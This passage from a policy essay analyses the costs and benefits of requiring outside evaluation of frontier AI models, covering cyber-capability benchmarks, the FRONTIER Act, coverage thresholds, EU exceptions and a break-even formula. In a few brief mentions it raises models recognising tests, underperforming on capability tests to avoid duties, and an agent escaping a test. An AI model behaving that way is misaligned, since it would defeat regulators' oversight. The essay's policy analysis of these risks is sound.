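Mougan and colleagues examine one danger, an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing evaluations. HonestCyberEval shows the model which part of the code contains a planted flaw, which makes the test cheap to run but unrealistic. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts and covers more stages of an attack, but evaluators have to set up several computer systems. CyberGym's results are the most reliable because it has the largest and most varied set of flaws, but it also appears to cost the most.

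All three evaluations pass the necessity test, because each can provide a certain level of information more cheaply than the other two. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first and move to the others only if there were signs of higher risk. A model that can't exploit a flaw after someone has pointed it out is unlikely to find one on its own. Success on this easier test is much weaker evidence, so a harder test would follow. One of the paper's co-authors helped create HonestCyberEval, but the paper treats it as the least realistic of the three.

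This approach saves money only if models fail the cheap test because they lack the capability, not because the testing was weak or the model recognised the test. A regulator could check by giving the harder test to a random tenth of the models that fail the cheap one. If some of them succeeded, the regulator would know that the cheap test was missing dangerous models.

The approach also fits the precautionary principle, which binds EU officials. Mougan and colleagues would continue with more demanding tests until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. They give this considerable weight against the burden on the developer.

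### Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk

The test under the FRONTIER Act would be whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

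Mougan and colleagues use proportionality to mean weighing the information from an evaluation against its burden, whereas the bill's standard compares the model's benefits with its dangers. A model with anticipated benefits of $500 billion and a 1% chance of contributing to a $10 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $100 billion. Its benefits outweigh the risk, so it would meet the bill's standard as literally written.

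Now suppose an extra evaluation and the repairs it prompts would cost $20 million and reduce the chance of disaster to 0.9%. They would save an expected $10 billion, or 500 times their cost, so a regulator applying proportionality should require the evaluation. But under the bill, a licensed evaluator (IVO) recommends the corrections that are "necessary to achieve acceptable levels" of risk mitigation. This developer has already reached an acceptable level, so the IVO might have no grounds to recommend the repairs.

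The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. An ageing model might have only $100 million of benefits left, while its known ability to help attackers creates $1 billion of expected harm. Another evaluation would fail the proportionality test because it would reveal nothing new. The bill's standard would be more useful here, since it would show that the developer had to add safeguards or withdraw the model.

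A legislature could use proportionality to decide what evaluators examine, and a stricter version of the bill's standard to decide what the developer must do afterwards. The stricter version would require every further precaution that saves more than it costs, even if the model's total benefits already exceed its total risk. Otherwise, the more useful a model was, the more avoidable risk its developer could leave in place. Anyone who argues from consent would want a further limit, because a model may endanger people who don't benefit from it.

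The bill's definition of catastrophe also leaves out harm spread over many incidents. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 separate frauds of $500,000 each, the victims would lose $5 billion, but none of the loss would count. The exclusion is defensible because lawsuits work better for such harms than for disasters, but the public shouldn't take a favourable assessment to mean that a model is safe in general.

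Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the idea of licensed verifiers, praises the bill for setting one public standard without writing a particular test method into law. But it wants the government to have more ways to make developers close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That criticism is reasonable. The bill lets a developer reject an IVO's recommendations, and an emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer could leave many serious weaknesses unfixed without facing an order.

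### Deciding which developers to cover

A rule for which models must be evaluated has to work before anyone has evaluated them. Each of the usual rules relies on something easier to observe than danger, so it misclassifies some models in predictable ways.

| Rule | Whom it may wrongly include | Whom it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute: 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in US laws | The developer of a large, inefficiently trained model with ordinary abilities | The developer of a smaller model that learned dangerous skills from a larger one |
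| Revenue: above $500 million in Illinois, in addition to compute | A retailer that trains one large model to manage its stock | A well-funded laboratory that sells little or gives its models away |
| Revenue and spending: the FRONTIER Act's two tiers, in addition to compute | A company that spends heavily on models with no dangerous abilities | A laboratory with huge spending but almost no revenue |
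| Measured capability | The developer of a capable model with excellent safeguards | The developer of a model that underperforms in the test |

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations counts as having systemic risk under the EU's rule but isn't a frontier model under the American laws. The EU's lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but also covers more that are harmless. Neither threshold counts the computing power a model uses while answering, although AISI found that this can change how capable the model appears.

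Training methods also improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year (an illustrative rate), a dangerous ability that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, and a model with that ability would fall below the American threshold. The FRONTIER Act would have the Department of Commerce review its thresholds every two years and consider such gains in efficiency, but the department could only raise them. The department should be able to lower them too.

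The EU's rule is more flexible. According to *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), the Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This lets officials correct a mistake in the threshold, but developers near the threshold are less certain about their duties.

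Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, says that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's tiers depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes it as setting duties according to what a system can do. The yearly audit requirement starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, counting affiliates. The thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion for "very large" developers, which also need an adequacy assessment.

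The revenue condition in the lower tier comes to only about $17 million a year, so most companies that spend enough will meet it. But a laboratory that had spent $9 billion and earned $40 million would escape the audit. One that had spent $30 billion and earned $4 billion would be audited but wouldn't need an adequacy assessment. The government's emergency powers would cover frontier developers of any size, so officials could suspend the first laboratory's model, but they would have no auditor to warn them about it.

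The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Taken literally, the revenue condition would exempt a new system during its first year. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, but the bill wouldn't have covered the model involved, which OpenAI had not released.

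Measuring capability is more direct. In a study for the Commission's research centre, Vanschoren argues that a highly capable model isn't necessarily dangerous and a less capable one isn't necessarily safe. He proposes combining tests of general ability with tests for particular harms. Developers would face the more expensive safety tests only if their model passed a capability threshold or they intended it for high-risk uses. But he acknowledges that safety tests are still developing, and that fixed ones may miss unforeseen harms. Someone also has to run the capability test on every model, and a developer that wants to avoid further duties has no reason to get its model's best performance on that test.

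Brundage and colleagues define a frontier model as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition keeps up with progress without a new law, but old models can remain dangerous. A model that can help an amateur make a weapon today could still do so in three years, when it may be far behind the state of the art.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, where Brundage works, supports audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The argument is that a small company's model can cause as much harm as a large one's. Mougan and colleagues would still consider the developer's size when weighing the burden.

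A legislature can separate the duty to undergo evaluation from the duty to pay for it. The law could require a cheap screening test for developers whose models exceed a training-compute threshold, and let officials add models that fall below it. Regulators could then use the screening results to decide which models need a deeper examination. Revenue would affect only how much a developer pays into a common fund, so a poor developer of a dangerous model would get a subsidy instead of an exemption.

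### Exceptions in the EU's Code of Practice

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the rules, signatories to the Code can release a model without outside evaluation if they have shown that it is comparably safe to another model, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

The exception for comparably safe models avoids wasted work. If evaluators have thoroughly examined a model and the developer then releases a smaller version with the same safeguards, a second examination would probably reveal little. But the comparison has to be reliable. GPT-6 Astra appeared better behaved than its predecessor in OpenAI's own simulation, but worse in AISI's test.

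Small differences can also accumulate. If each model could be 5% riskier than the one before it and still count as comparable, the tenth successor could be 63% riskier than the original. A law with this exception should therefore require a comparison with a model that outsiders have examined. It should also treat each risk separately, because a model may be no better than its predecessor at biology but much better at hacking.

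The exception for developers that can't find an evaluator is harder to leave out while experts are scarce, since it would be unreasonable to punish a company for failing to hire an evaluator when none is available. However, a developer could abuse the exception by offering a low fee or setting impossible deadlines, then reporting that nobody accepted. A regulator could check this by asking qualified evaluators whether the developer had approached them and on what terms.

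A law could also postpone the evaluation instead of waiving it. The developer would release the model with tighter limits on its most dangerous uses, and evaluators would examine it within, say, three months. This would suit models that the developer can restrict or withdraw after release, but not open models.

### How deeply to look, and when to look again

Brundage and colleagues recommend level one of their assurance scale for frontier AI generally and level two for the most advanced developers. At level two, auditors get more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess more of the company. Legislators could adopt this division, but they should also require every report to state its assurance level, because a conclusion that a developer's safeguards are adequate means much less if the auditor took most of the facts from the developer.

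The depth of an evaluation should also depend on the decision it informs. A level-one examination may be enough to decide whether a minor update needs more testing. It would only weakly support releasing the weights of a model that might help people make biological weapons, since nobody could reverse the release.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, an evaluator might report that a model's biology safeguards work as long as its filters are on and customers can't retrain it. If the developer later offered retraining as a service, the finding would lapse without anyone having to prove that the model had become dangerous.

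The FRONTIER Act combines a schedule with such triggers. An IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risk required more frequent reports. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplementary report. The Department of Commerce could order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a substantial modification, such as releasing a model's weights or letting customers retrain it.

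An IVO allowed to choose how often to report can use its knowledge of the developer to decide. But an IVO that charges for each report could earn more by reporting more often, and one that wanted to please its client might report as rarely as allowed. A fixed yearly fee would remove the financial incentive to report more often. Developers in the lower tier would have only a yearly audit and could release several models between audits, so the law should also let officials order an audit after a serious incident.

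### A break-even calculation

A simple formula can help a legislature compare an evaluation's expected benefits and costs. All the figures here are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Chance that a serious flaw survives the developer's own tests | 0.8% |
| *s* | Chance that the evaluator catches the flaw and the developer repairs it | 50% |
| *H* | Expected harm from such a flaw if nobody catches it | Unknown |
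| *C* | Cost of the evaluation | $10 million |
| *f* | Chance of a false alarm when there is no such flaw | 5% |
| *D* | Cost of a false alarm | $50 million |

Net benefit = *r* × *s* × *H* − *C* − (1 − *r*) × *f* × *D*

The evaluator prevents the harm in 0.4% of cases (0.8% × 50%). The evaluation costs $10 million, and false alarms add an average of about $2.5 million. The mandate therefore pays if:

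*H* > $12.48 million ÷ 0.004 ≈ $3.1 billion

*H* is an average over all possible outcomes, including those in which nobody exploits the flaw. It would reach $3.1 billion if each surviving flaw had a 1% chance of causing a $310 billion disaster, or a 10% chance of causing a $31 billion one.

The break-even point varies greatly with *r* and *s*.

| Chance that a flaw survives (*r*) | Evaluator catches 50% | Evaluator catches 25% | Evaluator catches 10% |
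|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 0.8% | $3.1 billion | $6.2 billion | $15.6 billion |
| 0.1% | $25 billion | $50 billion | $125 billion |

A mandate is thus easiest to justify for developers whose own testing is poor. For a very careful developer, the same examination might be worth its cost only if a flaw could cause an enormous disaster. The value of *s* also depends on whether developers repair the flaws that evaluators find. If evaluators caught half the flaws but developers repaired only four fifths of those, *s* would be 40% and the break-even point would rise to $3.9 billion. If a developer already invites good outside testers, *s* and *C* should include only what the mandate adds.

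Delay can matter more than any of this. In the earlier example of a large developer, a 28-day wait cost society about $540 million. The break-even point would be about $138 billion if every evaluation delayed a release that long, or $9.2 billion if only false alarms did. Evaluating a model before release may catch flaws sooner and so prevent more harm, but it would have to be much more effective than evaluating it later to make up for such a delay.

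Screening, by contrast, lowers the break-even point. Suppose a $1 million screening test sends one model in five to the full $10 million evaluation and misses a tenth of the flawed models. The average cost falls to $3 million and there are fewer false alarms, so the break-even point drops from $3.1 billion to about $1 billion. Even if the screening test missed half of the flawed models, the break-even point would be only about $1.7 billion. This is a strong argument for the staged testing that Mougan and colleagues recommend, as long as officials keep checking how many flawed models the first stage misses.

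### What the formula leaves out

A developer that expects an examination may test more carefully beforehand. If the extra care cut the chance of a surviving flaw from 0.8% to 0.6%, the break-even point would fall to about $2.5 billion. A mandate might even deter carelessness so well that evaluators never found anything, and a formula that counted only their discoveries would then include the mandate's cost but none of its benefit.

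The formula also omits the benefit of shared knowledge, which can help both other developers and potential victims. Among the drawbacks of evaluation, it omits harm from the evaluation itself, such as an agent escaping a test, and the risk that a favourable report makes a developer complacent.

The formula also gives every dollar of loss the same weight, whoever bears it. A false alarm mainly costs a developer and its customers, who chose to deal with each other, while the harm may fall on people who had no part in the decision. A legislature could give harm to these outsiders extra weight. Counting it double would halve the break-even value of *H*. The weight is a moral and political judgement, so legislators should state it openly rather than hide it in an estimate of *H*.

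### Deciding when the inputs are unknown

Nobody can measure *H*, and the evidence on what outside evaluators catch doesn't give a reliable value for *s*. A legislature can still work out what it would have to believe for the mandate to be worth its cost. Suppose a surviving flaw causes either an average of $100 billion in harm or none, and we don't know which. With the other figures unchanged from the original example, the mandate is worth its cost if there is at least a 3% chance that the higher figure is right.

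Supporters could take this too far by imagining ever larger disasters until any cost seemed justified. The worst flaws may be the hardest to find. If evaluators would catch only 5% of the flaws that could do $100 billion of harm, the higher figure would need a 31% chance of being right. Anyone who cites an extreme disaster to justify the requirement therefore has to explain how evaluators would find the flaw that would cause it.

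If a mandate's benefits exceed its costs under nearly every plausible set of figures, the exact size of the net benefit doesn't matter much. If the conclusion depends on one figure, it may be worth paying to improve that estimate before deciding. Regulators could learn about *r* and *s* from how much the flaws found by staff and outsiders overlap, and from tests with deliberately planted faults.

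While that work is under way, a legislature could require inexpensive screening tests and compliance audits that don't delay releases, and reserve more expensive examinations for models that produce worrying results. This limits the cost if the danger turns out to be small. It also gives less protection against a disaster in the next year or two, so someone who thinks one is likely would reasonably want deeper examinations sooner.

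A decision not to require external evaluation also needs a justification. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), a proposal for reforming how the US government examines regulations, points out that the responsible White House office weighs the costs and benefits of rules that agencies want to issue. It doesn't do the same when an agency decides not to act, although inaction may make many catastrophic risks worse. A fair comparison would apply the same cost-benefit analysis to having a mandate and to not having one.

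### Writing a useful review clause

A legislature will probably get some of these numbers wrong, so it should plan to revisit them. The number of disasters prevented would be a poor measure of success, though it is the most obvious one. With the original figures and 20 evaluations a year, evaluators would have a 67% chance of catching no serious flaw in five years, and they would raise about five false alarms in that time. The public might conclude that the mandate had failed even if it was well worth having.

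For the same reason, only about one alarm in 13 would be genuine. Officials should have someone check an alarm quickly before imposing a long or expensive restriction, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. A review should look at how often evaluators found planted faults, how well repeat audits agreed, how many smaller flaws developers fixed and how long evaluations took. It should also examine incidents involving models that the mandate didn't cover, because these could show that a threshold was too high.

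The FRONTIER Act puts time limits on its harshest measure, orders restricting a model. A provisional order would normally last no more than 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce made a new finding. The bill sets no expiry date for the audit duties. Adding one would force Congress to look at the evidence, but opponents could end the mandate by blocking a vote. A safer clause would require a public review every two or three years, keep the mandate in force unless Congress changed it, and let the regulator tighten or relax the thresholds, test methods and frequency of evaluation.
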